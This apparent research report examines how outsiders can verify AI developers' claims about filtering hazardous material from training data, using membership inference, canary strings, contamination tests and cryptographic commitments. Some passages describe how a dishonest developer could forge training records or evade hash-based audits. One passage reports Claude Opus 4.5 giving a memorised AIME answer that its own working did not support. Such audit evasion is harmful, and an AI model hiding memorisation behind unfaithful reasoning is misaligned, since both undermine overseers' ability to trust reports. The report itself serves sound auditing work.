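Evaluators could replace the invented numbers with measured ones by running both tests on models whose filtering they know. EleutherAI's 18 public models are a start, but they all come from one group and are much weaker than the leading commercial models. More developers would have to release matching pairs of models, including some with the best available suppression, before anyone could reliably measure the test's accuracy.

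### What a high score means

A high score on a well-designed test refutes a capability claim, but it doesn't show that the developer lied about running a filter.

The filter may have missed too much. Roland and colleagues simulated this by labelling only half of their training data, so the filter removed nothing from the other half. On the subjects they had tried to remove, the filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training. A filter that misses half of the hazardous documents may therefore achieve very little. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a filter catches 95% of them and far fewer remain.

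The knowledge may also come from permitted data. Maiwald and colleagues took their largest filtered protein model, which had been trained without any viral proteins, and trained it further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. A perfect filter for viral proteins would have let all of this data through, yet the further training improved the model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins. It closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33% on another.

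Critics of filtering expect this problem to grow, because a very capable model could work out a missing fact from general chemistry and physics. The widening gap in larger models seems to be evidence against this, but it is weak evidence about the strongest current models. The largest model tested had only 5 billion parameters, and the experiments mostly measured how well models predict text, not whether they could reconstruct missing knowledge through long reasoning.

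O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with abstracts suggests that a model with a search tool can look up what it never learned. Evaluators should therefore test the model without search to find out whether a filter worked, and with search to find out how much the finished product could help an attacker.

### Who can run the tests

The most informative tests need the most access. "Closed" in the table means that the developer keeps the weights to itself.

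| Test | What the evaluator needs | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quiz | A way to send questions | Any user, but with the safeguards on | Anyone |
| Answer probabilities | The probability of each answer, and a similar model that never learned the material | Usually only with the developer's help | Anyone who has a similar model |
| Internal activity | The model's internal signals and, to flag hidden answers, a copy from before the suspected change | Only with the developer's help | Anyone, if the earlier copy is public |
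| Further training | The weights, or a service that trains the model on the evaluator's text | Only with the developer's permission | Anyone with the chips and the text |
| Comparison with an unfiltered twin | A second model trained without the filter | Only with the developer's help | Anyone, if the developer released the twin |

Outsiders can test open-weight models fairly thoroughly, and these are also the models where filtering matters most. To test closed models, they depend on the developer or a government. The EU's AI Office can in principle demand a model's weights, but other governments mostly rely on developers' cooperation.

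Events in autumn 2026 showed how fragile that cooperation can be. Britain's AI Security Institute has typically tested leading models before release. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure first.

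The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that the Trump administration had soon reversed the request, allowing American developers to give the institute early access again. Neither company immediately commented on the reports.

The institute can question a released model as any customer can, but it can infer little from a refusal about what the model has learned. Early access is more useful if the developer also switches off the safeguards. Training the model further would be the most informative test of a filter, but early access doesn't automatically include permission to do that.

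### Which claims the tests can support

Evaluators can directly test a claim that a model lacks a capability, but a low score supports the claim only for the methods they tried. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack might get more out of their models than theirs did. A developer could reasonably claim that its model "scored within two points of chance on these questions, with safeguards off, before and after further training on 300 million tokens of related text", but no such test can support the claim that "the model does not know how to make weapons".

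Scoring a model's answers is a poor way to check a claim about what its training data contained. A few thousand hazardous documents might have no measurable effect on the answers, and a high score might come entirely from harmless documents. Testing whether a model learned from one particular document checks the content more directly, but it requires different methods.

How well testing the model can support a process claim depends on how well the filter worked. An effective filter can leave a pattern that is hard to explain otherwise: normal scores in ordinary biology, chance scores on weapons-related questions and slow relearning. A weak filter like Anthropic's experimental one leaves almost nothing for an outsider to detect, even though the developer did run it. The developer could also train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and let evaluators compare them. This would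 show that the filter can work, but evaluators would still have to trust that the developer used the same filter on the data for its largest model.

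## Whether a model reveals which documents it was trained on

An outsider with a copy of a hazardous document can try to check a content claim without seeing the training data, by inferring from the model alone whether it learned from that document. Researchers call this membership inference. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), Shokri and colleagues introduced the idea by training imitations of the target model, called "shadow models", with and without a particular record. They then checked which kind the target behaved like.

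If tests on large language models could reliably show which documents they were trained on, outsiders could refute a false claim about the training data's contents without the developer's help. So far, such tests work badly for single documents but much better for whole collections.

### How the test works

The test relies on the slight advantage a model has in predicting text it learned from, and it takes four steps:

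1. Run the document through the model and record the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. The document's score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities: score(d) = (1/n) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it).
2. Correct for how predictable the document is anyway. A press release full of stock phrases scores high even if the model never saw it. The best correction is to subtract the score from a reference model, which should be as similar as possible but not have learned from the document.
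3. Score other documents of the same kind that the model certainly never saw, and set a threshold that only a few of them exceed, say 1%. This is the false-positive rate.
4. Flag the suspect document if it scores above the threshold. The share of documents from the training data that the test flags is the true-positive rate, which corresponds to a filter's recall.

Researchers usually summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that a random document from the training data scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Anyone accusing a developer of a false claim needs a low false-positive rate, but a test with a respectable AUC may still identify very few training documents when that rate is 1%.

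### Why one reading leaves a faint trace

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, directly measured the trace that a training document leaves in a model. They repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts, matched each pair on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data. The institute's released model was a nearly perfect reference because it had gone through this stage on the same data in the same order, apart from the swapped documents.

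When the model saw a new document once, the document's score rose by an average of 0.0221, which means the model gave each token a probability about 2% higher. The effect is small because each adjustment to the model's parameters averaged over about 2.1 million tokens, and a paper of 10,000 tokens would make up less than 0.5% of those. Later adjustments then weaken the effect. Documents seen in the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 adjustments kept only 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage.

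Training on related documents can also raise a document's score. Scores for arXiv papers that neither model had seen in this stage rose by 0.0421, because the retrained model had learned from other arXiv papers. That is nearly twice the effect of including a paper itself, so a tester without unseen papers for comparison would wrongly conclude from such a rise that the model had been trained on the papers being tested. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) also points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with text inside it, and that a paraphrase inside the data may preserve sensitive information without matching the original.

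Repetition makes the trace much stronger. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers up to 32 times, and the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. The test began to detect most of the papers, at a 1% false-positive rate, somewhere between four and eight copies. A weapons manual reposted on many websites should therefore be easier to detect than a journal article that appears once. But developers usually remove duplicates, which reduces this advantage.

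### Early results that mostly detected dates

Several early papers reported that membership inference tests reached an AUC of about 0.8 on large language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that these papers counted documents from before the model's training cutoff as seen and later ones as unseen. One benchmark compared Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023. A test could do well on it by detecting recent events or changes in style, without detecting whether the model had trained on the text.

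Researchers confirmed this with "blind" methods, which look only at the text and never query the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, note that blind methods can do far better than published tests on the same benchmarks. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, list eight earlier benchmarks, four of which separate seen from unseen documents by date. They built a cleaner benchmark by matching the two groups on quality, date and vocabulary. When they deliberately reintroduced mismatches, the AUC of existing tests moved by as much as 0.42, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

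*Excess Separability* (2026) reports that, without the date difference, Duan and colleagues did barely better than chance at identifying the training documents of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. This could have meant that the tests were poor or that the documents left only faint traces in the models.

To test whether a model reveals which documents it was trained on, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with up to about a billion parameters and used one of the strongest known tests. For each target model, they trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of web documents. They then compared how a document was scored by models trained on it and by models that weren't. When the targets were trained for one pass on the amount of data recommended for their size, the AUC never reached 0.7. Giving one small model two passes over half the data, instead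 of one pass over all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. A large part of the problem therefore seems to be that training leaves only faint traces of each document, which even a test using this much computation couldn't overcome.

Shi and colleagues tried 18 less compute-intensive tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The best averaged 0.68 across all training stages, but much of that came from a set of maths problems that was unusually easy to detect. One of the two best tests, which compares the model's score with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, averaged only 0.59 on pretraining data. The tests worked better on larger models, but only up to 13 billion parameters.

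| Study | Model tested | Reference available to the tester | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | Up to about 1 billion parameters, one pass | 128 models trained for the purpose | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| Shi and colleagues | OLMo 2, 1 to 32 billion parameters, pretraining data | None, only a compression program | 0.59 on average |
| Banaei and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B, documents seen once in a late stage | None | Within 0.07 of guessing |
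| Banaei and colleagues | The same | A model trained on the official data in another order | About 0.75 |
| Banaei and colleagues | The same | A near-identical twin | 0.77 |

Even the last result isn't good enough to accuse anyone over a single document. With one threshold for all kinds of text, the test detected 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 100 of 10,000 suspect documents were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about four and falsely flag 99. The best version, which used a separate threshold for each source, detected 31.4%, so it would correctly flag about 31, still with 99 false alarms. No outsider has a near-identical twin of a commercial model, so real tests would probably do worse.

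### Pooling evidence over a collection

A tester can tell much more reliably whether a model was trained on a collection of documents than whether it was trained on a single one. Each document gives a weak, noisy signal, and averaging over many documents cancels out much of the noise. This method is called dataset inference, and Maini and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024.

Banaei and colleagues found that 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The tester needed 14 pairs when the reference model was the official model trained on the data in another order, and 87 when it was a public copy of the model from before the late stage of training, which is the most an outsider is likely to have.

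Pooling could expose the developer in the running example that trained on a million unfiltered journal articles. The number of pairs needed rises with the inverse square of the trace's strength, so if the trace in a commercial model were a tenth as strong as in this experiment, the test would need about a hundred times as many pairs. With a close reference model, that is 1,300 pairs, and a publisher with a million articles could easily supply its half.

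Pooling is less useful for finding the hazardous documents that a working filter missed. If the filter has a recall of 95%, only 1 in 20 of the hazardous documents in the raw data reached the model. A tester who collected hazardous documents from the web would therefore see an average effect one-twentieth as large. The test would need about 400 times as many pairs, or 5,200, and few people have that many documents that are useful for making weapons.

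The tester also needs a matching set of documents that the model never saw. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) explains that these must come from the same distribution as the suspect ones, meaning they can't differ systematically in style, subject or date. Otherwise the test can indicate that the model was trained on documents it never saw. A journal publisher might use manuscripts it hasn't yet released, but these would be newer than the published articles.

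### Marker strings

Authors can make their documents easier to trace by adding a canary string. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) defines it as a unique sequence of characters that lets people check whether a model trained on a document. The best-known one is in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Its creators put the same long random string in every test file so that developers could search for it and drop those files. If a model can recite the string without looking it up, its training data almost certainly contained it, because the string is too long and random to guess.

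Several leading models have recited a canary string. The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

OpenAI says in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that parts of BIG-bench, a set of tests for language models, were "inadvertently mixed into the training set", and that it therefore left BIG-bench out of its results. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays an experiment in which someone tested a version of GPT-4 without chatbot training on 19 BIG-bench tasks. The model perfectly recalled large portions of code from four of them.

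Google confirmed that it chooses not to filter on marker strings and instead looks for the text of the test questions, so Gemini 3 Pro is not an example of a failed filter.

Claude Opus 4.5 is the closest public case of a filter missing something it should have dropped. In the model's system card, Anthropic says that it dropped documents containing marker strings, including BIG-bench's, but the model could still recite BIG-bench's string. The process claim could be true, since Anthropic may well have run the filter exactly as it said. The content claim, that no document with the marker remained, appears to be false. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic's public statements don't explain how the string got in. Someone might have posted it with extra spaces, for example, so that an exact search missed it, or it might have entered in a later training stage.

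A marker is about the easiest thing to filter for, because it is one fixed string. A filter for weapons material has to recognise an idea in any wording or language, so if Anthropic's marker filter let some documents through, a weapons filter very probably does too. However, many papers and blog posts quote the BIG-bench marker, so reciting it doesn't prove that a model was trained on the tests.

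Journals could, in principle, put a unique string in papers on dangerous pathogens as a marker. Developers could then easily filter out these papers, and anyone could test a model by asking it for the string. But attackers could also search for the marker to find the papers, and older papers and unofficial copies wouldn't have it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that markers depend on developers knowing about them and choosing to act on them. A dishonest developer could delete the string and train on the paper anyway.

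### Tests for leaked benchmark questions

Developers also filter out benchmark questions, because a model trained on the answers gets inflated scores. Outsiders have more practice checking claims that benchmark questions were removed than claims that weapons information was removed, since the questions are usually public.

One test compares a model's results on old and new questions. OpenAI said that GPT-4's results on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, were free of contamination. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) reports that GPT-4 later solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. This is strong grounds for suspecting contamination but not proof, because the sample is small and the newer problems may have been harder.

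A cleverer test uses the order of the questions in a benchmark file. This order is often arbitrary, so a model that never saw the file should be no more likely to assign the highest probability to the published order than to any shuffled one. If the tester compares the published order with 99 random shuffles, a model that hadn't seen the file would rank the published order first only 1 time in 100. The shuffled copies contain the same words as the original, so the tester doesn't need to find matched unseen documents. The same approach might work for an arbitrarily ordered list of dangerous compounds, but it can't work for an ordinary article, whose paragraphs make sense in only one order.

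A model's answers sometimes reveal that it was trained on documents its developer tried to filter out. In an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the model answered a question from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its working ended with the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it wrote 237, the correct answer to the question. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation, searched the training data, and found rephrased questions and official solutions that its filters had missed. One of those filters dropped documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a benchmark. Anthropic calls such filtering "not an exact science" in the system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6.

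Anthropic could confirm its suspicion because it had the training data. OpenAI also searched GPT-3's training data, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the search found 132 questions from one benchmark and nearly all of several others. Outsiders can notice a strange answer, but they can't search the training data to confirm what they suspect.

### Why a negative result proves so little

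If a model reproduces a long, distinctive document, that is strong but not quite conclusive evidence that the document was in its training data. Shen and colleagues point out that models can sometimes produce a passage word for word without having been trained on it. Reproducing a random marker is better evidence than reproducing ordinary prose, which a model might piece together from similar texts.

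When a model fails to recite a document, the tester learns almost nothing about whether the model was trained on it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that their test ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 of which were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each document and measured how likely it was to continue with the next 50. Even for the easiest of the 713, they would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting those next 50 tokens. An outsider who tried a few hundred prompts would almost certainly have found nothing, and might have wrongly concluded that the documents weren't in the training data.

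*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) proposes a way to look for positive evidence that a model did not train on a dataset. The method compares how the target model and a set of reference models rank the same texts. This might help a developer wrongly accused of using a particular archive. But it can only test collections the tester names, while a content claim covers everything in the data.

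Also, different training data can in theory produce the same parameters, so nobody can prove from a model's parameters that a document was absent. An example is a toy model whose single parameter is the average of its training data. The numbers 2 and 4 give a parameter of 3, and so do 1 and 5, so someone who sees only the 3 can't tell whether the data included a 4. Training adjusts a large model's parameters using the average of the changes computed from each document in a batch, so two different batches with the same average have the same effect.

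In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), Thudi, Jia and colleagues applied this argument to machine unlearning, the attempt to remove a document's influence from a trained model. They showed that a developer could "forge" a training record by replacing batches that contain an unwanted document with others that have nearly the same effect. Training according to the forged record would produce almost the same model without using the document. They concluded that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it followed.

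Baluta and colleagues objected, in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), that the difference between nearly the same and exactly the same matters, because small errors grow during training. They found recorded training steps that no other set of examples could have reproduced exactly. This is encouraging for an inspector who has exact records of each step, but it doesn't help an outsider who has only the finished model. To prove that a document was absent, the developer would have to commit to the dataset in advance, as cryptographic exclusion proofs require.

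### Who could test for weapons material

*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) notes that the most widely used methods assume the tester already has samples of the suspect text. The WMDP team's biology papers are only a stand-in for weapons material, but there are enough of them for a pooled test. A government could build a better collection from material it has classified or asked publishers to withdraw.

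The tester would also need the model's token probabilities, and getting them for most closed models requires the developer's help or a regulator's powers. Chatbot training doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. When Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the official later stages that turn OLMo 2 into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

A regulator that can search the training data has less need for these tests, because it can look for the documents directly. But it could still use a pooled test to check whether the developer had shown it the data it actually used. Suppose the AI Office searches a developer's dataset for 2,000 virology papers and finds none, but a pooled test gives strong evidence that the model was trained on them. Either the test is misleading, perhaps because of a poor choice of unseen papers, or the dataset is not the one the developer used.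 The AI Office would then have good reason to ask for the training logs.

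## The case for cryptographic commitments to the training data

A developer that wants to be able to prove later that a document was absent from its training data can publish a commitment before training begins. This short value fixes the dataset's contents, so inspectors can check the developer's later answers against it, and the developer can't show them a cleaner dataset than the one it committed to.

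Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, argue that a cryptographic commitment to the training data could reconcile regulators' demands for openness with companies' wish for privacy. The developer could reveal the committed data to a regulator, or keep it private and prove individual facts about it. To answer an auditor's question, the developer would compute the result privately and release it with a proof that the computation was correct.

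### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character in the file gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A commitment has to be binding, which means the developer can't later substitute a different dataset, and hiding, which means it reveals nothing about the data. A hash is binding, but it doesn't fully hide a document, because anyone with a copy can hash it and compare. The developer can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to each document before hashing.

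A single hash of the whole dataset would also be binding, but then the developer couldn't prove anything about one document without handing over all the others. A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. For four documents A, B, C and D and a hash function H:

- hA = H(A), hB = H(B), hC = H(C), hD = H(D)
- hAB = H(hA, hB) and hCD = H(hC, hD)
- root = H(hAB, hCD)

The developer publishes only the root. To prove that C is in the dataset, it sends the inspector hD and hAB. The inspector hashes C, combines the result with hD to get hCD, combines that with hAB, and compares the outcome with the published root. To fake a match, the developer would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

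Doubling the number of documents adds only one level to the tree. Ten billion documents need 34 levels, so an inclusion proof consists of 34 hashes, or about 1 kilobyte. Building the tree also takes little compute. If the 9.9 billion filtered documents in the running example average 4,000 characters, they come to about 40 terabytes. One processor core hashing a gigabyte a second would process them in 11 hours.

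### Proving that a document is absent

In the tree above, an unwanted document X could be anywhere, so the developer would have to reveal every hash to show that X is missing. The developer can avoid this by using each document's hash to determine its place in the tree.

Suppose hashes were three binary digits long, giving eight places from 000 to 111. A belongs at 000, B at 011, C at 101 and D at 110, and the other four places hold a standard "empty" value. The inspector asks about X, whose hash is 100. The developer sends the value at 101, the combined value for 110 and 111, and the combined value for the whole left half of the tree. The inspector starts with "empty" at 100, combines it with these three values and gets the published root. If X were at 100, the result would not match the root.

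A real tree has 2^256 places, far too many to store, but nearly all are empty. Empty branches of the same height all have the same value, so the developer stores only the occupied parts. With 10 billion documents, the path from an empty place typically meets the occupied part of the tree about 34 levels below the root, so an exclusion proof also takes about 1 kilobyte. Proofs for all 24,453 biology papers from the WMDP team would take about 27 megabytes.

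A dishonest developer could put X at 010 and then correctly show that 100 is empty. Anyone who later checks that the model was trained on the committed data must therefore also reject documents in the wrong place.

An exclusion proof also covers only one version of the dataset. Balan and colleagues describe a system that proves a company has deleted someone's data from a training set, but its users would have to check every later update to make sure the company hadn't put the data back. A developer that adds data in later training stages would likewise need a commitment for each stage.

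### Proving that a classifier passed every document

Exclusion proofs cover only documents that somebody has listed. For everything else, the developer could prove that its filter passed every document in the committed dataset. With classifier W from the running example, it would work like this:

1. The developer commits to the dataset and to W's parameters.
2. For each document, it proves in zero knowledge that the document is in the dataset and that W scores it below 0.90.
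3. It combines these proofs into one and shows that they cover every document in the tree.

The inspector learns that all 9.9 billion documents scored below 0.90, but not what they contain or how W works. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) uses a similar proof for a membership inference test, in which the prover reveals only whether a score passes a threshold.

To make such a proof, the developer writes the classifier's calculation as equations between whole numbers and commits to the intermediate results. The inspector can't recheck every equation, so the proof relies on random challenges. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain one widely used method, called sumcheck. The developer claims that a sum of 2^n terms has a certain value, and each of n random challenges halves the number of terms, until only a small calculation is left to check. A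 false claim is overwhelmingly likely to fail. Sumcheck suits neural networks because they consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and each entry in the result is a sum of this kind. For other functions, the developer shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

AI models normally calculate with rounded decimals, which makes their calculations very slow to prove. Yoon and colleagues estimate that, with such numbers, proving the main matrix multiplications for a single token in one of the 48 blocks of a 14-billion-parameter model would take 34 hours. With whole numbers, it took 95 seconds. But careless conversion to whole numbers can ruin a model. When the team replaced some functions in a 7-billion-parameter model with tables of 65,536 entries, the model became useless at predicting text. It recovered when they used a finer table for just one of those functions. The developer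 should therefore run the whole-number version of W as its actual filter and measure recall on that version.

### What the proof would cost

Proving has become much faster. *ZKTorch* (2025) cut the time to prove a calculation by GPT-2 from 3,601 seconds to 599 on the same hardware. The table below compares later results and one from 2024. The figures for zkLLM and zkAgent come from Xia and colleagues, and those for Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). The third column shows the proving time divided by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters the model uses for each token.

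| System | Reported result | Trillionths of a second per parameter and token | Zero-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on one GPU | 30 | Yes |
| zkAgent, 2026 | GPT-2, 0.3 seconds per token on a server without GPUs | 2,400 | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU | 0.7 | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 401 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token, 111 tokens a second on one GPU | 0.6 | Yes |

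Suppose W has 100 million parameters and the documents average 1,000 tokens. At Sable's speed and its price of 6.4 cents per 4,096-token proof, proving W's scores on all 9.9 billion documents would take one chip about 22 years and cost about $480,000. A thousand chips would finish in about eight days. Linking the text to the Merkle tree would add little, since Solberg measured the main part of a proof of hashing at 2.8 microseconds per 64 bytes, or about 20 days on one chip for all the documents.

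This estimate could be far too low, because nobody has shown that these speeds carry over to a small classifier. When Solberg tested a model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, proving took about ten times as long per parameter used. At that rate, the bill would be nearly $5 million. At zkAgent's speed, one server would need about 75,000 years. Sable also isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg warns that about 20,000 proofs would leak a model's secret parameters. FlashProve avoids that problem, but Anthropic built it to prove a language model's output rather than how a company filtered its data.

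A developer could save money by running a cheap check first. With a word list like the one O'Brien and colleagues used, the developer would have to prove the result of the word check for every document, but W's score for only about 8% of them.

Random sampling would save far more. After the developer publishes the root, the inspector picks documents at random and asks for proofs of their scores. Suppose a million journal articles bypassed the filter by mistake and ended up in the committed dataset, and W would have scored 50,000 of them at 0.90 or higher. Those 50,000 would be about 1 in every 200,000 documents in the dataset, so 600,000 proofs would have a 95% chance of including at least one. At Sable's price, the proofs would cost about $30. If the dataset contained only a few dozen such documents, the sample would probably miss them, but it would catch a whole source that never went through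 the filter.

Proofs can also require less computation if inspectors accept weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to a record of the model's calculation and opens only selected parts. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. However, the method relies on assumptions about how easily different calculations can be told apart, and each proof reveals some of the model's parameters.

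### What has been built so far

In 2025, Balan and colleagues identified the step from raw data to training data as a major gap. They suggested closing it by combining proofs of individual filtering decisions, but knew of no complete pipeline that had been built. Systems existed for parts of it, including ZKAUDIT, which lets a developer prove answers to questions about a hidden dataset and model. Its costs range from $108 for a copyright audit to $8,456 for the most demanding type.

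Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) come closer to a filtering proof in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, though only for fine-tuning on up to 200,000 question-and-answer pairs. They put each example in a Merkle tree with its source, licence and a tag such as "medical" or "finance". They then prove that training stayed within a limit for each tag, for example 600 medical examples per pass through the data. Each training step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, and checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds.

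A developer could use the same method with a tag for weapons material and a limit of zero. But the proof shows only that the developer respected the tags, so it would still be valid if someone had tagged a dangerous virology paper as "general". A proof of W's scores would fill that gap.

Even that proof wouldn't establish the content claim. The 5,000 hazardous documents that remain in the running example all scored below 0.90, so a valid proof would cover them too. A developer could even commit to a classifier that scores every document at zero. The inspector therefore has to test W. Once the developer has committed to W, the inspector can hand over 1,000 newly labelled hazardous documents, and the developer can prove how W scores them without revealing W. Balan and colleagues describe existing systems that prove a hidden model's results on public tests. The inspector would need new documents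 for each test, since the developer would have seen the old ones.

### The exact-match problem

Shen and colleagues object that cryptographic methods depend on exact matches. The same paper may have different line breaks on a journal's website and in a university archive, which gives it two unrelated hashes. Proving that one copy was excluded does not rule out the other, or a paraphrase or translation. A dishonest developer could defeat the proof by adding a single space to the document. Shen and colleagues conclude that cryptography may work mainly for data with one possible form, such as the time of a training run.

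Agreeing on how to normalise text solves the easiest part of the problem. Before hashing, the developer and the inspector both convert the text to lower case, remove punctuation and extra spaces, and standardise special characters. The two copies of the paper then have the same hash, unless one includes a page header or a corrected typo.

The developer can handle small edits by hashing overlapping pieces of documents instead of whole documents. A 3,000-word paper contains 2,981 overlapping pieces of 20 words. Changing one word alters at most 20 of them, so someone would have to change about 150 evenly spaced words to leave no piece intact. If documents average 750 words, the tree for the running example would hold about 7 trillion pieces, but it would grow only from 34 levels to 43. The exclusion proofs for one paper would take up to 4 megabytes. Harmless articles also quote from dangerous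 papers, so the inspector would have to consider how many of a paper's pieces are present rather than object to every match.

Neither method catches a translation. To catch one, the developer would need to match documents approximately by meaning. A language model can turn each document into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even in different languages. The developer would then prove that no committed document's numbers are too close to those of a listed document. But this means proving a model's calculation for every document, as with classifier W, and the matching would make errors. A news report about a dangerous paper might be a closer match than a translation of the paper's methods section. For reworded material, a proof about a good classifier is probably a better use of effort, since a classifier can recognise hazardous content that nobody has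 listed. Exclusion proofs are more useful for exact or lightly edited copies of the worst known documents.

### Who holds the list

A list of the worst documents would show an attacker what to read. A developer that had the list could also pass every test by removing only those documents. A government or public institute would therefore have to hold the list and keep it from the developer.

Sending the developer only hashes wouldn't keep the list secret. The developer could hash its own raw data, including everything its filter removed, and find the documents that match.

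The developer could instead give the list holder every hash in the tree. The hashes for 9.9 billion documents take up 317 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. The holder could rebuild the tree, confirm that it produces the published root, and look up its documents without telling the developer which ones. The lookup works only if the holder can compute each document's hash, so the developer would have to leave out the secret random numbers. Anyone with the hashes, including a publisher preparing a copyright lawsuit, could then check whether any document they had a copy of was in the tree. A developer would probably agree only if the holder had to keep the results confidential.

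Private information retrieval would reveal less to the holder. In a simple version, the holder sends an encrypted list with a one at the place it wants to look up and zeros everywhere else. The developer multiplies each entry in its database by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results without decrypting anything, so it doesn't learn which entry the holder wanted. When the holder decrypts the total, it gets only that entry. If the database contains exclusion proofs, the holder can check the answer against the root to make sure the developer didn't fake it. But the developer has to process the whole database for every query, because skipping an entry would require knowing that the holder didn't want it. The developer would also have to limit the number of queries, or the holder could still map much of the dataset.

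Balan and colleagues mention a related method for lawsuits. A company could use a model to find documents that match a subpoena and prove that it hadn't tampered with the results, without exposing the rest of its data. This method might have settled some of the publishers' disputes with OpenAI over its searches.

### Whether developers have published commitments

The filtering statements and AB 2013 summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discussed earlier don't come with cryptographic commitments to the training data. LAION's stored image fingerprints are similar to a commitment, but they didn't bind any developer to the data it used for a model.

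Lawsuits are a more plausible reason for a company not to publish a commitment than cost or trade secrets, since a root is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about where the data came from. A court could order the developer to open the commitment, and the developer could no longer dispute which documents it covered. The developer would also have to keep the full dataset for as long as it wanted to answer questions about it.

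A developer has to commit to its data before training but can produce the proofs years later. It could therefore publish a root for its next model now and wait until proofs about its classifier become practical to compute.

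## Whether a proof can cover the whole of training

A root published before training fixes the contents of a dataset, but the developer in the running example could still train on a million unfiltered journal articles as well.

A proof of training would close this gap, because it is evidence that a model resulted from applying a stated procedure to the committed data and nothing else. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), who present a proof of training for decision trees in *ZKBoost*, note that showing that certain content was absent takes two proofs, one about the training and one about the data. Exclusion proofs and proofs of a classifier's scores supply the one about the data.

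A government could repeat the whole training run and compare the results, but doing this routinely would mean spending as much on computing as all the developers combined (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*). Two runs on the same data also produce slightly different models, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. Practical methods therefore check only part of the run, or make the developer prove each step.

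### Checkpoints and statistical tests

Developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at intervals during training. In a 2021 scheme called proof of learning, the developer hands over its checkpoints, data and code. The inspector reruns training between a few pairs of consecutive checkpoints and tests whether each result is close to the later checkpoint. Researchers soon found ways to fake records that early schemes of this kind accepted.

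Choi and colleagues made such records harder to fake and cheaper to check. Their main test looks for the same trace as membership inference, but at the checkpoint just after the model trained on a document, when the trace is strongest. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they measure:

memorization(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the record is accurate, memorization of a batch of documents should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on them. Testing 1% of the documents at each checkpoint takes about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself.

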